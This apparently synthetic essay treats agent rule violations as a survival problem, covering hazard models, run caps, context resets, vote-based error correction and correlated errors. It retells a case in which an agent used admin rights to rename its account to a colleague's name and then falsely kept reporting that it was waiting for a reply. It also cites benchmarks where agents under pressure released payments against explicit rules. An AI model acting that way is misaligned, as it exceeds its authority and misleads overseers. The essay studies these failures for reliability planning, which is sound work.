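# How long an AI agent should run, and when to reset its context, under constant and escalating risk

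## Steps, violations and hazard: the background

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools. It runs a command, edits a file or sends a message, reads the result and chooses its next action, often for hours and without a person approving each one. Any of these actions can break a rule. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide how long to let it run, how reliable each action must be, and whether clearing its working memory partway through helps. These decisions depend on how the risk changes over time. It may stay the same at every step, rise gradually during the run, or jump after the agent first breaks a rule. A limit that suits one pattern can be wasteful or useless under another.

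### How an agent runs

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program called the harness sends the model a text containing the instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's request. The model either returns a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the end of the text and sends the whole text back. A *step* is one such cycle, in which the agent reads, acts and receives a result.

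The text the model reads is its *context*. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so before its 400th action the model rereads the previous 399 and their results. According to Bolin, a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, which could exhaust the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. An unbroken sequence of steps that share one growing context is a *run*. The whole piece of work is a *job*, which may take one run or several.

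Codex also keeps its requests stateless, meaning each one contains everything the model needs and doesn't rely on a stored conversation. Step 12 can therefore influence step 400 only through the text it left in the context or the changes it made to files and outside systems. Clearing the context removes the text but doesn't undo those changes.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the context as the agent's working state, a record of observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. A false belief can enter this record alongside true ones, and later steps build on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. It had logged into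 the chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

### A failed task and a broken rule

The agent in that case failed its task and also went outside the task's scope by renaming the account. A *violation* is an action that breaks a rule the agent had to follow, whether or not the task succeeds. *Deviation* covers both violations and ordinary task errors.

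Wang and colleagues define a task as complete if the final state meets the goal. Policy-compliant completion also requires every action along the way to be authorised. An agent can therefore write a faulty line of code at step 30, fix it at step 50 and still complete the task, but if it discloses a confidential record at step 30, nothing it does later can make the run compliant. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, scores runs in the same way. It labels each tool call 1 if it violates those limits and 0 if it doesn't, and the run takes the highest label of any call, so a single violation marks the whole run as a violation.

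Task failures and violations occur at quite different rates. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen systems on business tasks such as customer support and payments. The scoring for 165 of the tasks included explicit prohibitions, which gave 2,640 trials. Agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of these trials but met the full requirements in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failures, 644 involved no violation, so treating the failure rate as the violation rate would overstate violations almost fourfold.

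The error can also run the other way, because sometimes the violation is what gets the task done. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) has 97 workplace scenarios in which the agent cannot reach the goal without breaking a rule. In one kind of scenario, the agent has to release a payment that requires two signatures, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The agent can stop and report the missing signature, or it can pay. Averaged over twelve open models, agents broke rules stated in an internal document in 32.2% of runs. The figure rose to 43.6% when the harness pushed the agent to finish, with an instruction at the start and up to six reminders whenever it stopped early. Under this pressure, 98.3% of violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen, so ignorance of the rule explains very few of them. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports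 similar behaviour when the user stays silent, assents or delegates. When the user asked for the basis of each action, the agent left the task unfinished and reported back.

An agent that succeeds in such a test has broken the rule, but one that fails may have tried to break it and bungled the attempt, so failure doesn't prove obedience. This matters because much of the evidence on long-running agents consists of success rates. For instance, Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that success falls with task length roughly as if each agent had a half-life. That finding is about completing tasks, and whether rule-keeping decays in the same way is a separate empirical question.

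### Hazard and survival

The *hazard* at a given step is the probability that a violation happens there, given what has happened so far. For the chance of getting through a run without any violation, the relevant hazard is the one for a run that is still clean. Write $h_t$ for this hazard at step $t$. The *survival probability*, the chance that a run of $N$ steps contains no violation, is then

$$S(N) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_N) = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-h_t).$$

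Suppose a run has three steps, with hazards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of finishing without a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.36. The same formula applies to task failure if $h_t$ is the probability of failing at step $t$.

The product holds even if the steps are dependent, because each $h_t$ is conditional on a clean history. If the steps are independent and equally risky, every hazard equals the same number $h$ and the product simplifies to $(1-h)^N$. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the average hazard at step $t$, taken over all runs that have reached that step without an error, from the hazard given one particular history. The hazard given an agent's own history is more useful for monitoring that agent live, but it is harder to estimate. Even the average becomes harder to measure late in a run, because fewer runs are still clean.

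### How the risk may change along the way

Under *constant hazard*, the probability of a violation is the same at every step, whatever came before. Similarly, a radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is no more likely to decay in the next second than one that has just formed.

Under *length-driven escalation*, the hazard rises as the run gets longer, even if nothing has gone wrong. One possible cause is context rot, which Anthropic describes as a decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its context grows. Context rot alone could make an agent less likely to follow a rule at the top of a very long context.

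*Deviation-triggered escalation* means that the hazard jumps after the agent's first deviation. The deviation stays in the context, where later steps may use it as a premise or a precedent. A run with such a deviation in its context is in a *contaminated state*.

The table gives an example of each. The figures in the two escalating rows are only illustrative.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 500, no deviation so far | Step 1,000, no deviation so far | Step 500, after a deviation at step 400 |
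|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Length-driven escalation | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Deviation-triggered escalation | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.020 |

Constant hazard and deviation-triggered escalation look identical until something goes wrong, so records of clean runs cannot be used to distinguish them. A jump in hazard triggered by the first violation cannot change the chance of that violation, but it changes how many follow. If an ordinary task error can also trigger the jump, the first violation becomes more likely.

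Real agents may not fit any of the rows neatly. *SafetyDrift* (2026) models the risk of a violation as depending on what data the agent has accessed, what capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. In its example, an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. Searching the customer database is a reasonable first step, but it gives the agent records that it could leak. This permitted action raises the risk, mostly regardless of how many steps the agent has taken.

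Hazard can also decline. According to IEEE's *Failure Rate*, the failure rate of manufactured parts typically falls at first as defective units drop out, then stays roughly level, and rises again with wear. Ord gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis for AI agents in 2026 and concluded that their hazard rates systematically decline as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why the usual data cannot establish this. The data are success rates plotted against the time each task takes a human, and they pool tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a constant failure hazard of 0.01 per step and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.1. The average hazard is 0.055 at the first step. After 20 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have failed, so the surviving attempts are mainly at easy tasks and their average hazard is about 0.022. The average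 has fallen by more than half, although the hazard never changed within any task. Zhao proves that the curves researchers commonly fit to such data can never rule out a hazard that rises within a task, however precise the measurements.

Other success data point towards rising risk, but they have problems too. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are about four times as long and the hazard is constant, it should succeed on about 33% of them (0.758 to the fourth power), but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The ten models together averaged 76.3% on short tasks. The same calculation predicts an average of about 34% on long tasks, but the observed average was 50.5%. Averaging over such different models makes this comparison less precise, but the result hardly suggests that hazard generally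 rises as tasks get longer.

The study also found that GLM-4.5 Air, another of the models, ended 1% of short tasks before completing the first subtask, compared with 25% of very long ones. The paper takes this as a sign that errors are correlated from step to step. It could equally mean that the long tasks were harder from the start, since an attempt that ends in the first subtask has had little time for problems to accumulate. Zhao found a similar effect in four controlled experiments on two open models, where asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. A drop in success on longer tasks is therefore weak evidence that risk rises during a run. Step-by-step records of the same tasks at different lengths would be much better evidence.

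### The tools in question

A *cap* ends a run after a fixed number of steps. The *run-length budget* is the largest number of steps that keeps the risk within a stated tolerance. A *scheduled reset* replaces the agent's context with an empty, shortened or summarised one at a fixed interval of steps. A *triggered reset* does this only when a person or a monitor has detected a deviation. *Compaction* is a reset in which a model summarises the older context and the agent continues from the summary, which may leave out a rule. A *checkpoint* is a saved state of the agent and its files that the operator can restore.

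Anthropic uses "context reset" more narrowly in a 2026 account of its work on long-running agents. There it means clearing the window entirely and starting a fresh agent with a structured handoff note, and compaction is treated as a separate technique. The distinction matters in practice because a summary keeps more of the old run than a fresh start does. Many agents already undergo some form of reset for reasons that have little to do with rule-keeping. Codex compacts its context automatically once it passes a size limit, and Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at as little as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) for some workloads to maintain performance.

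### The running example

Suppose an agent does a 1,000-step job in one run, and the probability of a violation is 0.001 per step while the run is clean. If the hazard is constant, the expected number of violations is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. The chance of no violations is $0.999^{1000}$, or 36.8%, so the chance of at least one is 63.2%. A violation is not certain even though the average is one, because some jobs will contain two or three and others none.

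A thousand steps is long compared with published tests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 agent runs on standard benchmarks, where the average length was 28 steps for one set of software tasks, 33 for command-line work and 10 for biology, with a maximum of around 200. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some runs are longer, such as one Anthropic describes in which a Claude model played Pokémon over thousands of game steps and read its own notes after each reset. Still, conclusions about step 900 are mostly extrapolated from much shorter runs.

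The figure of 0.001 is a round number chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Published violation rates can't easily replace it, since they usually count runs, not steps. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the median run under pressure to finish had 41 tool calls. A constant hazard that produced the 43.6% violation rate over 41 calls would be about 0.014 per call, fourteen times the figure in the example. But those scenarios force a choice between the goal and the rule, which most everyday work does not, and the rates for individual models ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. The risk is also uneven within a run, because most of it falls in the few steps where the agent has to choose between paying without a required signature and leaving the payment unfinished.

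## Run-length caps and per-step targets when the risk per step is constant

Under constant hazard, a run of $n$ steps stays clean with probability $(1-h)^n$. Suppose an operator accepts a probability of at most $\tau$ that a run contains a violation. Then $(1-h)^n$ must be at least $1-\tau$, and taking logarithms gives the run-length budget:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-h)} \approx \frac{\tau}{h}.$$

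At the running example's hazard of 0.001, a 5% tolerance gives 51.3, so the agent may run for 51 steps. The shortcut $\tau/h$ gives 50, which is close enough for most purposes. A 1% tolerance allows 10 steps, and a 10% tolerance allows 105. The shortcut becomes too strict when the tolerance is large. At 50%, it gives 500 steps, while the exact formula gives 692.

### The per-step target and the cost of testing it

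Fifty-one steps is about a twentieth of the job. An operator who wants all 1,000 steps done at a total risk of 5% needs a more reliable agent, and the same equation shows how reliable. For a job of $N$ steps,

$$h = 1-(1-\tau)^{1/N}.$$

With $N$ = 1,000 and $\tau$ = 0.05, the target is about 0.000051, or one violation in 19,500 steps. That is roughly a twentieth of the hazard in the running example.

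Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this target takes about 58,400 test steps without a violation. An agent with hazard $h$ completes $M$ steps without a violation with probability $(1-h)^M$. Once that probability falls to 5%, the tester can rule out a hazard of $h$ or more with 95% confidence. The number of steps required is roughly $3/h$. A test designed to allow one violation needs about 92,500 steps.

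An agent that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 58,400 clean steps. Even an agent with a tenth of the target hazard passes only 74% of the time. In practice, an agent has to be far better than the target to reliably show that it meets the target.

If the hazard is constant, the 58,400 steps can come from runs of any length, for example 1,168 runs of 50 steps. If it isn't, short runs provide no evidence about the risk at step 900. Testing 59 complete jobs of 1,000 steps avoids this problem. If all 59 are clean, the tester has 95% confidence that the risk per job is below 5%, however the hazard changes during the job. This takes only about 600 more steps, so it is the better test wherever full-length jobs are practical. Either way, the test jobs must resemble the real ones, because tens of thousands of steps spent listing files are weak evidence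 of how an agent will behave when it has to decide whether to release a payment.

### Why splitting the job doesn't help

An operator with a 51-step budget and a 1,000-step job might divide the job into twenty runs of 50 steps and clear the context after each. Each run then has a 4.9% chance of a violation, which is within the tolerance. But the chance that all twenty stay clean is

$$(0.999^{50})^{20} = 0.999^{1000} = 36.8\%,$$

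exactly as before. The operator has met the 5% tolerance twenty times and still faces a 63.2% chance of at least one violation in the job.

Resetting the context doesn't reduce a constant risk, because the chance of failure at each step doesn't depend on how many steps came before. An agent that has completed 950 steps without a failure has a 95.1% chance of getting through the next 50, the same chance a fresh agent has of getting through its first 50.

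Resets can even add risk, because an agent with an empty context has to reread the instructions, open files and check what is already done. Under constant hazard, each of these steps is as risky as any other. If each of the twenty runs needs 10 extra steps, the job takes 1,200 steps and the chance of any violation rises from 63.2% to 69.9%. If those 10 steps count toward a 50-step cap, only 40 steps per run are left for the job itself, so it takes 25 runs and 1,250 steps, and the risk is 71.4%.

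If a reset makes each later step safer, for instance by bringing the rules back to the top of a short context, then the hazard depends on what is in the context, and the constant-hazard model is wrong for that agent.

### What a cap still buys

A cap does limit how much an agent can do before someone checks its work. Under constant hazard, a violation is equally likely at any step, so if a person inspects the work only at the end of a 1,000-step run, the average violation goes unnoticed for about 500 steps. With an inspection every 50 steps, the average delay is about 25 steps. The shorter delay can greatly reduce the damage from a leaked password or a wrong entry in a payment system.

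Inspections also prevent repeat violations if the operator stops the job when one turns up. If the operator checks every 50 steps and catches every violation, the average number of violations per job falls from 1 to about 0.65. The chance of at least one violation is still 63.2%, and jobs with a violation now end early unless the first one occurs in the last scheduled run.

All of this benefit comes from the inspection. If the harness starts the next run automatically and nobody reads the record, twenty capped runs are no safer than one long run. A cap that ends the job for good lowers the risk only because the agent does less work.

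### Ord's half-life model

Constant hazard has been more than a convenient assumption. In 2025 it looked like a fair description of real agents, at least for task success. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, and had measured each task's length by the time a human expert needs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* explains the decline in success on longer tasks with a single number per agent, a constant probability of failure for each minute of human working time. Success then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, the agent's half-life $T_{50}$. The longest task the agent can do with success probability $p$ is

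$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

This is the run-length budget measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The table applies it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a fraction of the half-life | Horizon if the half-life is 59 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes |
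| 99% | 0.0145 | 51 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds |

METR estimated the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, which is 0.25 of the half-life. The model predicts 0.32, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. They fitted some agents better than METR's curves and others worse. Overall they fitted about as well, with one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. He ran no formal statistical comparison and called the evidence suggestive.

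The last two rows of the table are extrapolations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he also drops the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

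A half-life also describes an agent's average over a set of tasks better than its chances on any one of them. METR cites a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task followed the same half-life, the agent would succeed about half the time on each task near its horizon.

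None of these horizons can serve as a run-length cap. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also measure whether the agent succeeds, not whether it follows the rules.

### Meeting a strict target by voting

Under Ord's original model, waiting for better AI models is a slow way to gain reliability. At the seven-month doubling time METR had measured, the 99.9% horizon would reach a given length about six years after the 50% horizon did. An alternative is to ask an imperfect AI model the same question several times and act on the answer that wins a vote.

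Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each call starts with a fresh context containing the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the system passes to the next call.

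The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and cheap and got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. A single pass through the puzzle would therefore contain about a thousand errors. To prevent this, the system keeps sampling answers for each move until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability $p$ on each sample, and all errors fall on a single wrong alternative (the worst case for the vote), the correct answer wins with probability

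$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p$ = 0.999, the chance that the wrong answer wins is about one in a thousand for $k$ = 1, one in a million for $k$ = 2 and one in a billion for $k$ = 3. Over a million moves, that means about one expected error with $k$ = 2 and about a 0.1% chance of any error with $k$ = 3. Meyerson and colleagues used $k$ = 3, and the system completed the puzzle without an error. Longer tasks need only slightly larger margins, because the required $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

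Under the formula, requiring a lead of two votes in the running example would cut the risk of the 1,000-step job from 63.2% to 0.1%, far below the 5% target. Most steps would then need two answers instead of one.

Under constant hazard, MAKER improves its odds through voting, since resetting the context after every step wouldn't help on its own. Small steps make voting practical because two answers about one move are easy to compare, whereas two plans for a long series of moves may differ somewhere even when both are mostly right. Small steps also keep the context short, and Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks.

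The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt contained a procedure for finding the next move, every position had exactly one correct answer under that procedure, and nothing happened in the outside world until the vote was over. An agent that writes emails has many acceptable next actions, so the system would need a way to decide which proposals are equivalent. It would also have to finish voting before sending anything.

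Voting can also fail to prevent violations, because it selects the most common action, which isn't necessarily a permitted one. Suppose a model under pressure to finish proposes the unauthorised payment in 70% of samples. With $k$ = 3, voting selects the payment about 93% of the time. Some of the models that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules in most of their runs, and voting could make such models worse.

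### Why the errors must be close to independent

The voting formula assumes that errors on different samples of the same step are independent. Suppose instead that each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being one the model always gets wrong, and that the model makes no errors on other steps. Its average error rate is still 0.001, but every vote on such a step goes to the wrong answer, so the risk over 1,000 steps stays at 63.2% however many votes the system collects.

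*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the probability of a situation where each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Shared noise that never pushes the voters below even odds only slows the majority's convergence on the right answer, but it can make extra votes almost useless. By the paper's measure of how sharply the vote concentrates, any number of voters with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to at most five independent voters.

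Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running their model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. This is only weak evidence against shared errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000, independent errors would coincide on an average of only 0.01 steps in that sample. If one error in ten recurred on the second attempt, the test would still find no overlap about 37% of the time. In the running example, with $k$ = 2, that much recurrence would raise the risk for the job from 0.1% to about 9.5% if the repeated errors were identical.

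The full puzzle gave a larger sample, and there the errors did cluster. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. When the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, this happened on many more steps. Discarding such answers reduced the number, and the final system rejected any answer that was misformatted or longer than 750 tokens. Step 10,241 still needed 18 votes, because in the wrong answers the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. The correct move eventually won, but if that mistake had been slightly more likely, it would have ruined the whole run.

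*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a later design that also votes on small steps, explicitly assumes independence, citing its use of different random seeds and sampling temperatures. Different seeds vary the random part of an answer but don't change the model's misconceptions. The paper also assumes that two wrong answers match with probability at most $1/(|\mathcal{Y}|-1)$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. For a question with four options, that is one in three.

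Measurements on exam questions are well above this limit. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, sampled eight answers per problem from two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on and off. On four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 61% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it. Reasoning made matches more frequent in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. It also made the model wrong less often and cut the share of problems that a vote could still get wrong by a factor of 2.7. On the main set of maths problems, voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement in either mode. These questions are much harder than a single move in a puzzle, so the figures don't carry over directly to small agent steps, but they do show that sampling again with a new random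 seed can often repeat the same mistake.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

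Whether an agent can meet a per-step error target of 0.000051 by voting therefore depends on how often the model reaches a step on which it is usually wrong. If that happens more than about once in 19,500 steps, no number of votes will meet the target. The average error rate is the wrong number to put into the voting formula because it doesn't show how often these steps occur.

### Caps in deployed products

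In 2023, soon after Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, its post *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with a cleared context. Microsoft explained that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, so the cap hardly affected them. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes an earlier post in which Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into an unsuitable tone. This supports a cap when risk rises during a session, because clearing the context every five turns would not have helped if the risk per turn were constant.

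The limits documented for current agents mostly serve other purposes. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a `max_turns` setting. When a run exceeds it, the toolkit stops with an error or returns a prepared message, such as a request to narrow the task. A copy of the toolkit's reference hosted by Tessl gives a default of 10 turns. Anthropic offers a similar turn limit and a spending limit in dollars for agents built on Claude. Without either limit, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own. One of Anthropic's sample programs sets the cap at 20 turns. For agents that Anthropic hosts, an operator can set a budget for a session, and Anthropic's demonstration uses 10 cents.

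*Max Iterations Exceeded*, by the software company Narrative, describes the company's iteration cap as a safety net against runaway tool loops and a ceiling on cost, since every round costs money. Both are good reasons for a cap, and neither depends on how the risk of a violation changes during a run. An agent stuck in a loop wastes money even if it never breaks a rule, and an agent can leak a database on its second turn after spending less than a cent.

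Docker's agent software can limit both spending and working time, and it applies these limits to a whole session. Its documentation points out that a 50-cent limit wouldn't be a ceiling if the user could spend it again on every message. But a new session gets a fresh budget, and so does an old conversation resumed after the server restarts. A run-length cap has the same gap, because it limits the risk of a violation in each run but not across the whole job. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, a 10-step run has a 1.0% chance of a violation, but a 1,000-step job split into a hundred such runs still has a 63.2% chance.

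## Caps and scheduled resets when risk rises with the length of the run

Splitting a job into shorter runs leaves a constant risk where it was. If the hazard climbs as a run gets longer, the same split can remove most of the risk, because every run ends before it reaches the dangerous stretch. How much it removes depends on how steeply the hazard climbs. Engineers often describe the lifetimes of machine parts with a Weibull curve, which also works for agents. It gives the probability that a run of $n$ steps contains no violation as

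$$S(n) = e^{-(n/s)^k}.$$

The scale $s$ sets how long runs typically last before a violation, and the shape $k$ sets how the hazard changes as a run gets longer. The hazard is constant when $k = 1$, rises when $k$ is above 1, and falls when $k$ is below 1. At $k = 2$ it grows in proportion to the number of steps, so step 1,000 is ten times as risky as step 100.

### What splitting a job does to the risk

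The quantity $(n/s)^k$ is the *cumulative hazard*, roughly the sum of the hazards at each step. Suppose an operator divides a job of $N$ steps into $m$ equal runs and clears the context between them, so that each run starts as good as new. The cumulative hazards of the runs add up to

$$m\left(\frac{N/m}{s}\right)^k = m^{1-k}\left(\frac{N}{s}\right)^k.$$

Splitting therefore multiplies the job's cumulative hazard by $m^{1-k}$. A job with a 50% chance of a violation in 1,000 steps has a cumulative hazard of 0.693. If the job is split into ten runs and $k = 2$, the factor is one tenth, and the risk falls to 6.7%. At $k = 1$ the factor is 1, and the risk stays at 50%. At $k = 0.7$ the factor is about 2, and the risk rises to 75%.

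| | $k$ = 0.7 | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard at step 1 | 0.0055 | 0.00069 | 0.0000007 |
| Hazard at step 1,000 | 0.00049 | 0.00069 | 0.0014 |
| Risk of the job in one run | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of the job in ten runs | 75% | 50% | 6.7% |
| Longest run with at most 5% risk | 24 steps | 74 steps | 272 steps |

Resets do harm at $k = 0.7$ because the first step of a fresh run is about eleven times as risky as the thousandth step of an uninterrupted one, and ten runs repeat those early steps ten times. An agent's risk could fall over a run in this way if its worst mistakes came from misreading the assignment at the start.

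The last row gives the budget for a single run, not the whole job. At $k = 2$, four runs of 250 steps each stay within 5%, but together they carry a risk of 15.9%. Keeping the whole job within 5% takes 14 runs of about 71 steps each. At $k = 1$, no number of runs achieves this.

The formula suggests that when $k$ is above 1, more resets are always better. Set-up work puts a limit on that. If every fresh run spends $c$ steps rereading instructions and checking files, the job's risk is lowest when each run lasts

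$$\frac{kc}{k-1}$$

steps, set-up included. With $k = 2$ and ten set-up steps, that is 20 steps, half of them spent on set-up, and the job's risk is 2.7%. With $k = 1.2$ the best length is 60 steps and the risk only comes down to 38%. As $k$ approaches 1, the best run length grows without limit and the benefit disappears.

A Weibull curve with $k = 2$ also overstates the benefit of resets, because it gives the first steps of a run almost no risk. A more realistic agent might start at the running example's 0.001 per step and climb steadily to 0.003 by step 1,000. Its chance of a violation is 86.5% in a single run of 1,000 steps and 66.7% over ten runs of 100. Even a reset after every step couldn't bring the chance below 63.2%, the risk for a constant hazard of 0.001, because a reset removes only the hazard that has built up during the run.

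It may not remove all of that part either. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents can degrade from one session to the next, as the memory they carry over drifts, even though the model hasn't changed. If the notes passed to each new run make it as risky as a run already 100 steps old, splitting the job into ten runs at $k = 2$ leaves a risk of 17.6% instead of 6.7%.

### Which measurement stays fixed

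In the table above, a rising hazard permits runs of 272 steps, while a constant hazard permits only 74. This difference comes from holding the risk at 1,000 steps fixed, because a hazard that rises over the run must then be lower in the early steps.

Suppose instead that an operator has tested only short runs and found a 5% chance of a violation in 50 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the risk is then 34% for $k = 0.7$, 64% for $k = 1$ and almost 100% for $k = 2$. The chance of a violation reaches 50% by step 184 at $k = 2$, compared with step 676 at $k = 1$. A good result on short runs is therefore weaker evidence that long runs are safe when $k$ is higher.

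Knowing $k$ matters less if the operator never exceeds the tested length. If a 50-step run has a 5% risk of a violation, twenty such runs have a 64% chance of at least one, whatever $k$ is. The value of $k$ only affects how this compares with a single 1,000-step run, which would be much riskier at $k = 2$ and considerably safer at $k = 0.7$. Capping runs at the tested length therefore at least makes the job's risk predictable, provided later runs do the same kind of work as the tested ones and start in the same condition.

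### The same rule in maintenance

Engineers have long faced this problem with machines. Under an age-replacement policy, they replace a part when it fails or when it reaches age $T$, whichever comes first. A planned replacement costs $c_p$ and a failure costs $c_f$, which is higher. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) gives the long-run cost per unit of time as

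$$\frac{c_p\,S(T)+c_f\,[1-S(T)]}{\int_0^T S(u)\,du},$$

where $S(u)$ is the probability that the part survives to age $u$. The top line is the average cost of a replacement, and the bottom line is the average time until one. If the hazard increases without bound, exactly one replacement age minimises this cost. *Estimating Distributions with Failure Rate Properties from Noisy Quantile Data* (2026) cites a related result from Barlow and Proschan, who wrote the classic work on the subject: with a rising failure rate, the cost curve has a single low point. If the hazard is constant, putting $S(u) = e^{-hu}$ into the formula gives a cost that keeps falling as $T$ grows, so the best policy is never to replace a working part.

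For an agent, $T$ is the interval between scheduled resets, $c_p$ is the cost of a reset and $c_f$ is the cost of a violation. With $k = 2$ and an even chance of a violation in 1,000 steps, the best interval is about 120 steps if a violation costs 100 times as much as a reset, and about 710 steps if it costs four times as much. The calculation assumes that the operator notices each violation and starts a new run. It also assumes that both costs can be put on one scale, which is hard for something like a leaked medical record.

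*Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) studies policies that replace each item when it fails and also replace all items at fixed intervals, even those that are nearly new. When failure rates rise with age, a policy that tracks the age of every item can do up to 50% better. An operator should therefore count the steps since an agent's last reset rather than the hours on a clock.

Software engineers apply the same logic to programs that degrade as they run, for instance by gradually using up memory. They call these scheduled restarts software rejuvenation. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a similar use of restarts for AI agents that ran for tens of hours with no assigned goal. After a few hours, the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though their coding tool compacted their context. The researchers began restarting each session every hour, with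 a five-minute warning so that the agent could update its memory files, and found that this helped. This evidence concerns idling rather than rule-breaking, though, and the paper's account of the resets includes no measured comparison with agents left running.

### Whether the hazard of AI agents falls or rises

All of this depends on $k$, and researchers disagree about its value even for ordinary task failure, where they have the most data. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's results and found $k$ below 1 for every model. According to Ord, the models' values cluster around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans, and hardly changed as models improved. The improvement came from a lower hazard at all times.

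Ord dropped his constant-hazard hypothesis because $k$ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve's better fit alone wouldn't have been decisive, because its extra parameter means it always fits at least as well as an exponential one. The change greatly shortens the horizon at high reliability. For an agent with a half-life of 59 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 51 seconds, while $k = 0.6$ gives about 3 seconds. Ord also points out that METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long.

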